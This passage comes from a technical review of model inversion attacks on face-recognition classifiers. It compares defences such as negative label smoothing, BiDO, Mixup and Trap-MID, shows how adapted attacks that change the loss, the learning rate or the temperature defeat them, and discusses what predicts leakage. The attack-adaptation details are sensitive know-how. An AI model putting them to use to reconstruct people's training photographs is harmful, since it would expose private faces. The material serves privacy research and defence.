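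These correlations are high, but they come from varying one setting at a time, and anything else that changes as a defence gets stronger would also correlate with attack accuracy. The relationship is weaker when different defences are compared. A defence that trains only the later layers on the private photographs reduced attack accuracy from 86 to 26 per cent, while confidence in strangers rose only to 0.48. BiDO+, a version of BiDO with extra training on strangers' faces, lowered that confidence from 0.60 to 0.22, yet attack accuracy rose only from 49 to 52 per cent. For BiDO at least, most of the protection must come from something other than confidence in strangers.

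Overconfidence also makes the recogniser worse at telling enrolled people from strangers. Suppose a security system accepts a face if the confidence is above a threshold, and the owner sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95 per cent of photographs of enrolled people. The ordinary model would then also accept 19 per cent of strangers, and the negatively smoothed model 98 per cent.

### Premature saturation

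The attacker's search starts from a random code, which generates a face that belongs to nobody in the private dataset. The attack changes that face until the model confidently classifies it as the target, so the model's confidence on strangers' faces affects the search. *Confidently Wrong* reports that on an ordinary model, confidence in the target rose gradually while the distance to the target's nearest private photograph fell. On a defended model, confidence approached its maximum early and the distance hardly changed. The gradient then shrank, and the search ended at a face that looked like someone else. The paper's term for this is premature saturation.

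In the earlier two-pixel classifier, the point (0.6, 0.4) is a third of the way from grey to the class mean. The confidence there is 0.69, and the first entry of the gradient is 1.24. With weights ten times larger, the confidence at the same point is 0.9997 and the entry is 0.013. The larger weights still point exactly towards the class mean, but an attacker who judges progress by the confidence has no reason to continue.

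However, a small gradient doesn't always stop a search. PPA uses Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a gradient that shrinks but keeps its direction still produces steps of about the same length. The unstable gradient directions that Struppek and colleagues measured are therefore probably a bigger obstacle for PPA than the shrinking gradient size.

Some searches also fail before they saturate. *Rank Matters* (2024) found that confidence stayed low throughout attacks on difficult targets in a negatively smoothed model. That model had been pre-trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. Negative smoothing obstructed the search much less when the model was pre-trained on a large collection of faces. The paper suggests that a network pre-trained on everyday objects has to change more to recognise faces, which gives the smoothed labels more influence over the result.

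### Changing the temperature

To test whether confidence itself affects the attack, the team behind *Confidently Wrong* rescaled the outputs of finished models. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/T}} .$$

A temperature above 1 makes the confidences less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Neither changes the order of the logits, so the predicted labels stay the same. In the two-pixel example, $T = 10$ exactly undoes the tenfold increase in the weights.

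Raising the temperature of a defended model from 4 to 35 lowered its confidence on unfamiliar inputs from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29 to 84 per cent. Sharpening an ordinary model raised its confidence on unfamiliar inputs from 0.38 to 0.94, and attack accuracy fell from 90 to 56 per cent. These results are better evidence than the correlations because only the scale of the logits changed, not the weights or labels.

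The test doesn't settle how confidence affects the attack, though. PPA's usual loss, the Poincaré distance, first divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values:

$$u = \frac{z}{\|z\|_1}.$$

Dividing every logit by the same $T$ leaves $u$ unchanged, so with this loss, temperature can affect only the selection of codes before and after the search, not the search itself. The experiments in *Confidently Wrong* use PPA with its default loss. In the model-swapping experiment, selection accounted for a much smaller loss of accuracy than the search did, so it would be surprising if selection alone explained a change of 55 points. Either the temperature test used another loss, or selection matters more on these models. The test is good evidence that overconfidence hinders the attack, but until someone establishes which explanation is right, it is weak evidence that a smaller gradient is the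 cause.

Overconfidence is a weak defence against an attacker who suspects it. An attacker who holds the weights can simply divide the logits by 35. A black-box attacker who receives all the confidences can do the same, because the logarithms of the confidences equal the logits up to a shared constant that the softmax ignores. This method fails only if the service rounds the confidences so heavily that they all become 0 or 1.

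### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Smith and colleagues tested how much of the reported protection depends on PPA's default settings. They kept the generator and the trained models fixed. In the search, they replaced the Poincaré loss with either ordinary cross-entropy or cross-entropy with negative smoothing, and made the initial learning rate ten times larger.

The smoothed loss uses the attacker's target class as the label and a factor of −0.05. As the confidence in the target approaches one, the direction that lowers this loss becomes

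$$0.05\,\Big(\nabla_x z_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\nabla_x z_k\Big).$$

The search then raises the target's logit relative to the average logit. Ordinary cross-entropy would give almost no gradient at this point.

The larger learning rate matters because PPA takes only 50 steps on FaceScrub. At a constant rate of 0.005, the default, Adam could change each number in the code by only about 0.25 in total, and PPA reduces this further by lowering the rate after steps 30 and 40. A rate ten times larger lets the search move several times as far, which helps if it starts far from the target or gets stuck near a poor solution.

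The table compares standard PPA with the best result from standard PPA and the two adapted attacks, for ResNet-152 models:

| Training | FaceScrub: standard | FaceScrub: best | CelebA: standard | CelebA: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| Negative smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
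| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |

Trap-MID protects a model by planting a hidden pattern for each class during training. Any image with the pattern gets that class's label, so the search can reach high confidence by drawing the pattern instead of the face. This defence did not make models overconfident about strangers on FaceScrub, where *Confidently Wrong* measured 0.35. The adapted attack still more than doubled the defended model's leakage, raising it above what standard PPA achieved on the undefended model.

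Struppek and colleagues had already tried to break negative smoothing by changing one setting at a time. Attack accuracy rose from 14 per cent to 19 per cent with a learning rate ten times higher, and to 24 per cent with cross-entropy. Smith and colleagues reached 47 per cent by combining the two changes, and 69 per cent by using the smoothed loss with the higher rate. A defence can thus withstand separate changes and still fail against a combination of them.

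The success of cross-entropy also suggests that a fading gradient is not the main obstacle to attacking a negatively smoothed model. Struppek and colleagues had replaced cross-entropy in PPA because its gradient fades at high confidence, and Yuan and colleagues confirmed by measurement that this gradient declines faster than that of the Poincaré loss. If fading were the main obstacle, going back to cross-entropy should have made the attack worse.

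The undefended models also leaked more under the adapted attacks, so part of each increase reflects a generally stronger attack. On FaceScrub, the gap between no defence and negative smoothing shrank from 72 points to 28. On CelebA it grew from 12 points to 34, because the adapted attacks were much more effective against the undefended model but barely more effective against the smoothed one. Negative smoothing may remove some information on CelebA, or the attack may need a different adaptation. With another architecture, DenseNet-169, negative smoothing gave no protection on CelebA even against standard PPA, which reached 53 per cent accuracy with smoothing and 50 per cent with no defence.

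The smoothed loss and higher learning rate do not improve every attack. IF-GMI is a related method that also adjusts the generator's intermediate features. With these settings, its accuracy rose from 9 to 53 per cent against negative smoothing but fell from 98 to 91 per cent against the undefended model. An attacker has to fit the search to the model, so testing a defence against one fixed search does not show how well it resists an attacker who adapts.

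### The disagreement over Mixup

Mixup is a common training technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

The share $\lambda$ comes from a Beta$(a, a)$ distribution, and a larger $a$ makes even blends more common. An image that is 60 per cent one person and 40 per cent another has targets of 0.6 and 0.4, so the model learns to change its confidence gradually between people.

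*Confidently Wrong* reports that Mixup hinders attackers, although this gradual change should help them according to the simple version of the slope claim. On FaceScrub, Mixup reduced PPA's accuracy from 85.93 to 10.93 per cent, while test accuracy fell only from 96.39 to 94.64 per cent. Confidence in strangers also fell, from 0.42 to 0.27. Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of two photo collections, two architectures and two attacks.

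Soft labels alone cannot explain this, since positive smoothing left attack accuracy at 86.27 per cent in the same tests. In the model's internal features, positive smoothing packed each person's photographs more tightly and moved different people further apart, while Mixup did the opposite. Searches on the Mixup model had smaller gradients and ended further from the target than searches on the ordinary model.

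Smith and colleagues got a very different result. Standard PPA scored 48.8 per cent against their Mixup model on FaceScrub, and the adapted attack scored 90.6 per cent. IF-GMI scored 76.1 per cent without adaptation.

Both studies used ResNet-152 networks that started from ImageNet weights, but Smith and colleagues mixed images with $a = 0.4$, while *Confidently Wrong* used $a = 2.5$. Each image contributes at least a quarter of the blend in 29 per cent of cases at 0.4, compared with 75 per cent at 2.5. Stronger mixing could explain much of the difference under standard PPA, although other details of training and evaluation also differed.

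The adapted attack shows that mild Mixup is a poor defence, but it doesn't refute the result for strong Mixup. Strong Mixup was tested only against the default versions of PPA and its extension PPDG, which also fine-tunes the generator, and neither team ran the adapted attacks on that model. A different loss and larger steps can often overcome weak gradients, so the 10.93 per cent would probably rise under the adapted attacks, but the size of the rise can't be predicted from the experiments with mild mixing.

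## Which properties of a trained model predict how much it leaks

Face recognisers with similar test accuracy can leak very different amounts. In the previous section's experiments, attack accuracy ranged from about 10 to over 90 per cent. Researchers have tried to predict leakage from a model's predictive power, how much information it holds about its training images, and its use of features that people can see.

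### Predictive power

*The Secret Revealer* contains a proof that models with more predictive power leak more. If the attacker knows nothing about the image in advance, the predictive power of model $f$ for class $y$ is

$$U_f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x) - \log p_f(y)\big].$$

Here $p_f(y \mid x)$ is the model's confidence in $y$, and $p_f(y)$ is its average confidence in $y$ over all images. The quantity is the average amount by which the image raises the model's log-confidence in $y$.

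The attacker in the proof is an ideal one who knows $p(x)$, the probability of every natural image, and combines it with the model's confidence by Bayes' rule, $p_f(x \mid y) = p_f(y \mid x)\,p(x)/p_f(y)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, compares the result with the class's true distribution. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid y)\,\|\,p_f(x \mid y)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}\Big[\log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\Big] - U_f(y).$$

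The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so any increase in predictive power reduces the attacker's error by the same amount.

Predictive power is not the same as accuracy, however. Suppose that two people appear equally often, and that A wears glasses in 90 per cent of photographs and B in 10 per cent. Three models that consider only the glasses give these results:

| Confidence in A with and without glasses | Accuracy | Predictive power for A | Attacker's estimate of how often A wears glasses |
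|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 90% | 0.14 | 60% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% | 0.37 | 90% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 90% | 0.22 | 99% |

All three are equally accurate, but only the middle one gives the ideal attacker the right answer.

The paper tested the theorem by raising predictive power with more training images per class, dropout (switching off random units during training) and batch normalisation. Attack accuracy generally rose too, on several architectures. This supports the claim, but each change also has other effects. For example, more photographs of a person make that person's average less noisy, which would help an attacker even if predictive power had no effect.

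Yeom and colleagues had earlier linked leakage to overfitting, which seems to contradict the theorem because an overfitted model predicts new images worse. *The Secret Revealer* attributes the disagreement to the two results assuming different attackers. Yeom and colleagues' attacker already knows the data distribution and wants facts about a particular training set, while the theorem's attacker wants to learn the distribution of a class.

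Test accuracy is a useful predictor of leakage when the training method stays the same. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer used PPA to attack ResNet-152 face recognisers trained on FaceScrub. Stopping training early lowered test accuracy from 95.8 to 91.7 per cent and attack accuracy from 88 to 63 per cent. But for a model trained with the TL-DMI defence, which had 91.1 per cent test accuracy, attack accuracy was only 16 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes an ideal attacker that doesn't need to follow a gradient to find the right image.

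### What HSIC measures

Several defences assume that a model leaks because its internal features depend too much on the input image. MID penalises an estimate of the mutual information between images and features. TL-DMI trains only the later layers on the private photographs, so that fewer weights can hold private information. BiDO penalises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z) = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\psi(Z)^\top] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z)]^\top\big\|^2 .$$

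The functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn the image $X$ and the features $Z$ into long lists of non-linear quantities. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every quantity in one list and every quantity in the other. Suppose $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $Z = X^2$. The ordinary covariance is zero, although $X$ determines $Z$. If $\phi$ also includes $X^2$, the covariance of $X^2$ with $Z$ is 2/9, and HSIC is about 0.05.

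BiDO adds two terms to the cross-entropy $L$, with $Y$ for the label and $Z_j$ for the features after block $j$ of the network:

$$L + \lambda_x \sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(Z_j, Y).$$

The first addition discourages features that depend on the image, and the second rewards features that depend on the label.

HSIC measures how the features depend on the input image. Even a network with random weights has features that depend on its input, though it has stored nothing about anyone. HSIC is therefore at best an indirect measure of stored information.

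Torp and colleagues measured it after each of the four main blocks of their ResNet-152 models:

| Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | HSIC after blocks 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |
| Negative smoothing | 90.6% | 16.0% | 71.6, 72.3, 72.3, 73.6 |
| BiDO, usual settings | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
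| BiDO, retuned | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |

The two most effective defences barely changed HSIC, and BiDO's usual settings slightly increased it. The label term probably causes the increase, because it has ten times the weight of the image term and features that depend strongly on a person's name also depend on the person's photograph. Removing the label term and reducing $\lambda_x$ to 0.001 lowered HSIC in the first three blocks, but the attack still succeeded for 81.5 per cent of reconstructions.

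This is strong evidence that lowering HSIC, as these defences measure it, doesn't protect a model, but weaker evidence about information in general. The fourth block receives only the third block's output, so it can't contain more information about the image than the third. Yet HSIC rises from 9.3 in the third block to 71.8 in the fourth. The measure must have missed much of the dependence in the third block, perhaps because those features varied too little for $\phi$ and $\psi$ to detect.

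### A network that memorises random labels

If memorisation caused the leak, a network that only memorised should be easy to invert. Torp and colleagues shuffled the names on the FaceScrub photographs and trained new networks on them. The ResNet-152 learned 99.6 per cent of the shuffled training labels but got 0.1 per cent of test photographs right, no better than guessing.

PPA failed on this network. Attack accuracy has no clear meaning when a "class" contains many people, so the measure was the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training photograph of its class, in the features of FaceNet, a separate face network. The average distance was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a network trained with correct labels. ResNet-18 gave almost the same figures, 1.251 and 0.781.

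The averaging part of the standard explanation also predicts this failure. A class of randomly chosen photographs has nearly the same mean as every other class. Suppose each class starts with 50 photographs of one person, and people differ from one another as much as one person's photographs differ from each other. Shuffling the labels then reduces the squared distance between a class mean and the overall mean by a factor of about 25. The first training step of a linear classifier stores the difference between these two means, so an attacker would have little to recover.

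The result counts against memorisation as the cause of the leak, but not against averaging over raw inputs. It also rules out a looser version of the storage claim, in which any stored class mean is enough for a leak. Súkeník and colleagues' theorem on neural collapse holds even for random labels, so a network that memorises shuffled labels can still have class weight vectors that match its feature means. Those means don't help an attacker if the images in each class have nothing visible in common.

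Memorised images may still be open to other attacks, such as the margin-based one described earlier.

*The Secret Revealer* tested an inversion attack on networks trained on handwritten digits with differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single training example on the finished model. Even under a very strict limit, the attack did better than a generator that used only public images, and tightening the limit sometimes helped the attacker. The paper suggests that a network prevented from learning individual examples may learn more of what the examples in a class have in common, which is what inversion recovers.

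### A network that never received most of the pixels

The third test removed information before training. Torp and colleagues added an input layer that multiplied each pixel by its own adjustable weight, and trained it with a penalty that pushed the less useful weights to zero. They then deleted the pixels with zero weight, which were the same 97.8 per cent in every photograph, and trained a new ResNet-152 on the result.

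| Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 95.8% | 88.1% | 0.781 |
| All pixels, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 0.852 |
| 2.2% of pixels | 91.0% | 59.2% | 0.819 |
| TL-DMI, all pixels | 91.1% | 16.3% | 1.072 |

Masking the pixels gave barely more protection than stopping training early, and slightly less when measured by FaceNet distance. IF-GMI, a stronger attack, reached an attack accuracy of 86.0 per cent against the masked model and 88.6 per cent against the early-stopped one.

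But the number of deleted pixels overstates how much information was deleted. About 1,100 of each image's 50,176 pixels remain, as many as in a 33 × 33 thumbnail. The procedure used the full photographs to select pixels that help tell people apart. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the remaining ones also reveal a good deal about the rest. The network can identify 530 people with 91 per cent accuracy, so it clearly receives enough information to distinguish their faces.

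The generator can supply much of what is missing. In the earlier three-pixel example, a generator had learned from public images that the first two pixels are always equally bright. If a model's owner deleted the second pixel from the training data, an attacker could recover the first from the model and use the generator to fill in the second. Torp and colleagues similarly attribute the completed faces to the generator. But the generator could not infer a birthmark that lay entirely within the deleted pixels, and neither attack accuracy nor FaceNet distance would show whether a reconstruction got such a detail right.

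The test does expose a gap in some mathematical privacy guarantees. These guarantees set a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate of the training data, meaning one that is right on average whatever the true values are. The trained model would be the same whatever the deleted pixels had been, so no unbiased estimate of them exists, and the guarantee for them is as strong as it can be. But the guarantee doesn't cover biased estimators, such as a face generator. A face generator would be badly wrong if the deleted pixels contained random values, but it can make a good guess because they contain parts of faces.

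### Robust and non-robust features

The last candidate is the kind of feature a model uses. An adversarial example is an image that a tiny, deliberately chosen change pushes into the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these changes work by reversing non-robust features, which are common in ordinary datasets. A robust feature, by contrast, stays predictive under such changes.

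The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used images that had been changed slightly until a network assigned them to a different class. Each image was then labelled with that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs correctly, so the tiny changes must have contained real information about the classes.

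A simple example shows what this means for an attacker. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. One pixel averages 0.7 in class 1 and 0.3 in class 2, a visible difference. Another 10,000 pixels average 0.505 and 0.495, a difference too small to see. A classifier that uses only the visible pixel is right on 97.7 per cent of images. One that sums the other 10,000 is almost never wrong, but changing each of those pixels by 0.01 toward the other class reverses nearly every decision.

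Because the pixels vary equally and independently, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to the difference between the class means, consistent with the storage claim. Inversion still gives a poor picture. An attacker who starts from a grey image reaches 99.9 per cent confidence when the visible pixel has changed only from 0.50 to 0.52, because most of the confidence comes from the faint pixels.

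Adversarial training removes this shortcut. It trains the network on the worst small change to each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

In the example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a faint pixel is on average 0.005 on the correct side of grey, and the worst allowed change moves it 0.01 the other way. Giving the faint pixel any weight therefore increases the loss, so training sets its weight to zero. The attacker now has to move the visible pixel to 0.68 to reach 99.9 per cent confidence, which is close to that pixel's class average of 0.7.

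Deep networks behave similarly. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that the internal features of robust networks are approximately invertible, so two images with matching features tend to look alike. Smith and colleagues plotted the input gradients from running PPA on different face recognisers. On adversarially trained models, the gradients traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

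Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a geometric reason, which Smith and colleagues summarise. A small change $\delta$ alters a model's output by about $\nabla_x f \cdot \delta$. If small changes unrelated to the class don't affect the output, the gradient has no component in those directions, so it points along directions relevant to the class. For an ideal classifier, this insensitivity and the gradient's alignment are equivalent. In experiments, several kinds of robust training produced both.

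Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, applied the idea to privacy by attacking CIFAR-10 classifiers with plain gradient descent, a gradient search at several image scales and a search through a generator. These attacks became feasible on adversarially trained networks but mostly produced fooling images on ordinary ones. This is good evidence that robust models have recognisable prototypes, but the pictures don't expose any private person because the classes are things like cats and lorries.

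Robust and non-robust features are less clearly separated than the example suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data and only exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. A model's accuracy on adversarial examples is therefore only a rough measure of which features it uses.

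### Training a model to use invisible features

If visible features cause the leak, a model that depends on invisible ones should leak less. Torp and colleagues tested this with anti-adversarial training, which adds a second term to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y'; \theta)\Big], \qquad y' \ne y .$$

For each photograph, the method picks another person $y'$ at random and finds a tiny change that pushes the network towards predicting $y'$. It then trains the network to label the changed photograph $y'$, which teaches it to ignore the visible face and rely on the invisible change. The method also keeps the ordinary loss, because invisible features alone did not give competitive accuracy.

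The team trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, adding the extra term to five chosen at random. Average attack accuracy was 84 per cent without the term and 6.5 per cent with it. In the main tests, the model trained with the term still had 93.9 per cent test accuracy, compared with 95.8 per cent for the undefended one. But the defended model was extremely fragile, and changes of at most 0.00001 per pixel, about a four-hundredth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, reduced its accuracy to 12 per cent.

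Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that the extra term caused the drop. It is less certain that the term removed the visible information from the weights, because it also changes the gradient that the attacker follows. Negative smoothing had a similar effect on PPA, but a label-only attack succeeded as well as it had without smoothing. Smith and colleagues' adapted attacks, which broke negative smoothing on FaceScrub, left the treated ResNet-152 at 5.8 per cent, so a poor match with PPA's default settings does not fully explain the protection. But PPA and the adapted attacks all follow the input gradient, so a label-only attack would be a better test of what the weights still contain.

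### Predicting leakage from robustness

Anti-adversarial training deliberately lowers robustness, and Torp and colleagues suspected that existing defences also lower it unintentionally. They measured each model's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under the most damaging of four attacks that could change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. At the usual limit of 0.031, nearly every model scored zero, so they used much smaller limits. Even the largest of these, 0.0025, is less than one brightness level. The models compared are therefore all extremely fragile and differ only in degree.

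They fitted the following model to 18 recognisers, which had either no defence or one of MID, BiDO and TL-DMI:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{\text{test}} + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected attack accuracy, $A_{\text{test}}$ is the test accuracy and each other $A$ is the robust accuracy at that limit. The fit had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.952 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of 4 percentage points. Leaving out test accuracy did not change the pseudo-$R^2$, but using test accuracy alone lowered it to 0.485.

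The equation has five coefficients but was fitted to only eighteen models, several of which share a defence or a dataset. The same three researchers, Smith and colleagues, later applied the published coefficients to 32 models trained in other ways, including negative smoothing, Mixup and adversarial training. The pseudo-$R^2$ fell to 0.317, with a typical error of 34 points.

They then refitted the equation to 16 models with the original kinds of training and again predicted the other 32. They measured leakage with standard PPA or with the strongest result from PPA and the adapted attacks, and judged the images with either the usual evaluator or an adversarially trained one:

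| Attack | Usual evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA | 0.598, error 28 points | 0.701, error 16 points |
| Strongest of PPA and adapted attacks | 0.655, error 21 points | 0.740, error 16 points |

Predicting leakage for kinds of training left out of the fit is a much harder test than the original regression, and 0.740 is good evidence of a broader relationship. An error of 16 points is still large for estimating how much a particular model leaks.

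Whether adversarially trained models leak the most, as expected, depends on how leakage is measured. With standard PPA and the usual evaluator, the most robust FaceScrub model leaked 43 per cent and the undefended one 82 per cent. With an adversarially trained evaluator, the same images gave 90 per cent for the robust model and 46 per cent for the undefended one. By FaceNet distance, where lower means more leakage, the undefended model leaked slightly more (0.806 compared with 0.849). The adversarially trained evaluator's results may therefore match the expectation better partly because it favours the kind of feature it was trained to use.

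Smith and colleagues also tried to predict leakage from the alignment score, the share of the input gradient that the generator can follow. On the 32 held-out models, its pseudo-$R^2$ was only 0.085. The comparable figure for the robustness equation is 0.598, which also comes from standard PPA and the usual evaluator. That equation has four predictors instead of one, but the gap is still wide. The model protected by Trap-MID's hidden patterns had an alignment score of 0.011, far below the undefended model's 0.144, yet an adapted attack reached 87 per cent on it. The score describes the gradients along one attack's path, and an attack with a different loss can follow another path.

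For most defences, the link with robustness is only a correlation, and something else could cause both fragility and privacy. For example, TL-DMI keeps early layers trained on everyday photographs, which might make the model fragile and, separately, leave it with less detail about faces. The evidence also comes mainly from two collections of celebrity photographs, three convolutional architectures and attacks that use the same face generator, although Torp and colleagues included a dataset of dog breeds.

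The relationship may not extend to other privacy attacks either. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six robust training methods and found that all six made it easier to tell whether a record was in the training set. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compared several kinds of adversarial training and found that the more robust models did not necessarily leak more.

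## What the recovered image shows, and how that is judged

An attack can have high accuracy without compromising anyone's privacy, because the targeted class may not represent a single person and the classifier used to count successes may misclassify the recovered images.

### Classes of one and classes of many

In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so a typical member of the class looks like that person. Shokri and colleagues, by contrast, inverted a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where each class contains 5,000 different aeroplanes, cats or lorries. None of the ten resulting pictures showed a recognisable object. The lorry came closest, vaguely resembling the average of all the lorry photographs.

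This is weak evidence that variety within the class caused the failure. Plain gradient search on an ordinary deep network usually produces noise even when the class is one person, and Mejia and colleagues later obtained recognisable pictures from adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, so a varied class can have a clear prototype. Even a sharp picture of a typical cat does not identify a particular cat, because averaging over $n$ individuals shrinks each one's distinguishing features to $1/n$ of their original strength. If one person in a class of 500 has a scar that changes a pixel's brightness by 0.5, the class average changes by 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

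A prototype that identifies nobody can still reveal something about a group. *GAMIN* (2019) describes a black-box attack that trains an image generator together with a substitute for the attacked model. One experiment targeted classifiers that sorted official portraits of members of parliament by skin colour. The reconstructions showed the outlines of faces and clothes, but the middle of the picture did not reveal skin colour, so the classifiers had apparently relied on contours. The paper suggests that showing the clothes alone might breach privacy, because it reveals something about the training set as a whole.

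### One person with several looks

Even a class of one person can vary, for instance if someone wears glasses in half of their photographs. The pixel average then shows faint glasses, while a search for high confidence tends to produce a face either with glasses or without them. Qi, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Model Inversion Attack via Dynamic Memory Learning*, show an attack in which early images of the target have glasses and later ones do not. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. A simpler possible explanation is that if many people in the dataset wear glasses, glasses do little to raise confidence in one person, and nothing in the loss preserves them.

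Their attack represents the target by several feature vectors instead of one. The paper calls these vectors prototypes, although they are not images. The first $\rho$ vectors stand for different looks of the target and the rest stand for features to avoid. With $h(\hat x)$ for the attacked network's features of a generated image, the attack maximises

$$p(\hat x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\rho} e^{h(\hat x)^\top w_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{h(\hat x)^\top w_i}} .$$

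An image scores well if it matches any one of the first $\rho$ vectors. Suppose a person's two looks have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). First take a single target vector in their average direction, (2, 2), and one vector to avoid, (0, 0). Both looks then score 0.88, and so does the blend halfway between them. With two target vectors instead, (4, 0) and (0, 4), the real looks score 0.98 and the blend 0.94, so the search favours the real looks.

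A second term keeps a running average of the features of earlier images in each class, and rewards new images whose features are closer to the target class's average than to those of other classes. Qi and colleagues report that this improves attack accuracy over earlier attacks by up to 6.26 per cent with a high-quality image prior, and by up to 20.8 per cent without one.

However, the attack learns its vectors from generated images, not private photographs, so some of the added variety may come from the generator. Attack accuracy also does not show whether the person ever wore the glasses in the picture. The paper's theoretical argument for greater diversity is unconvincing too, because its optimum gives every class the same probability, whereas a successful attack gives the target class a high probability.

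### Whether a class's general look is private

The dispute over whether model inversion breaches privacy goes back to the warfarin attack. That attack predicted patients' genetic markers up to 22 per cent more accurately than guesses based on how common each marker is. But it was only about 4 per cent more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, criticised the study in 2016, and Shokri and colleagues take up the criticism. The relation between genes and dose holds for all patients, so a model that learns it also helps an attacker guess the genes of people whose data its makers never had. The makers could prevent this only by building a model that had not learned the relation.

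*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) turns this argument into a test. It takes the attack's accuracy on people outside the training data as the baseline, and counts only the excess as a leak. For the warfarin attack, it puts the excess at 3 per cent and calls it negligible. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues defend the same principle in a debate about the United States census. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S. smokes can infer that his risk is higher. They argue that the studies did not violate his privacy, because otherwise science itself would count as a privacy attack.

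Others object that general patterns can harm individuals. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) argues that published data may reveal previously unknown patterns, which can then expose individuals. It adds that a wrong belief about someone can do as much damage as a correct one. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) lists the recovery of class representatives as a potential breach in its own right.

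For face recognisers, the baseline test counts against the critics of model inversion. Removing one patient hardly changes the warfarin model, because the other patients show the same relation. But removing one person's photographs from a face recogniser's training data removes everything the model learned about that person's face. Nobody else's data could have supplied it, so almost all of a successful reconstruction counts as excess. The smoking argument therefore applies to models whose classes contain many people, but not to models with one person per class.

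The harm from a recovered image depends on what the attacker already knew. The people in FaceScrub and CelebA are celebrities, whose faces anyone can look up. For a private person, the link between name and face may be what the model's owner promised to protect. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), which examines model inversion under data protection law, cites the 2015 worker study as evidence that people can identify someone from a reconstruction.

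### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy might seem to offer a way out, since it puts a mathematical limit on what a model reveals. In its simplest form, a randomised training method $M$ satisfies it with parameter $\epsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

A small $\epsilon$ means that one record can hardly change the result. In image classification, a record is usually one photograph. If $k$ photographs change, the bound applies $k$ times, so the factor becomes $e^{k\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, one photograph can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 11 per cent, but a hundred photographs of the same person can raise it by a factor of about 22,000.

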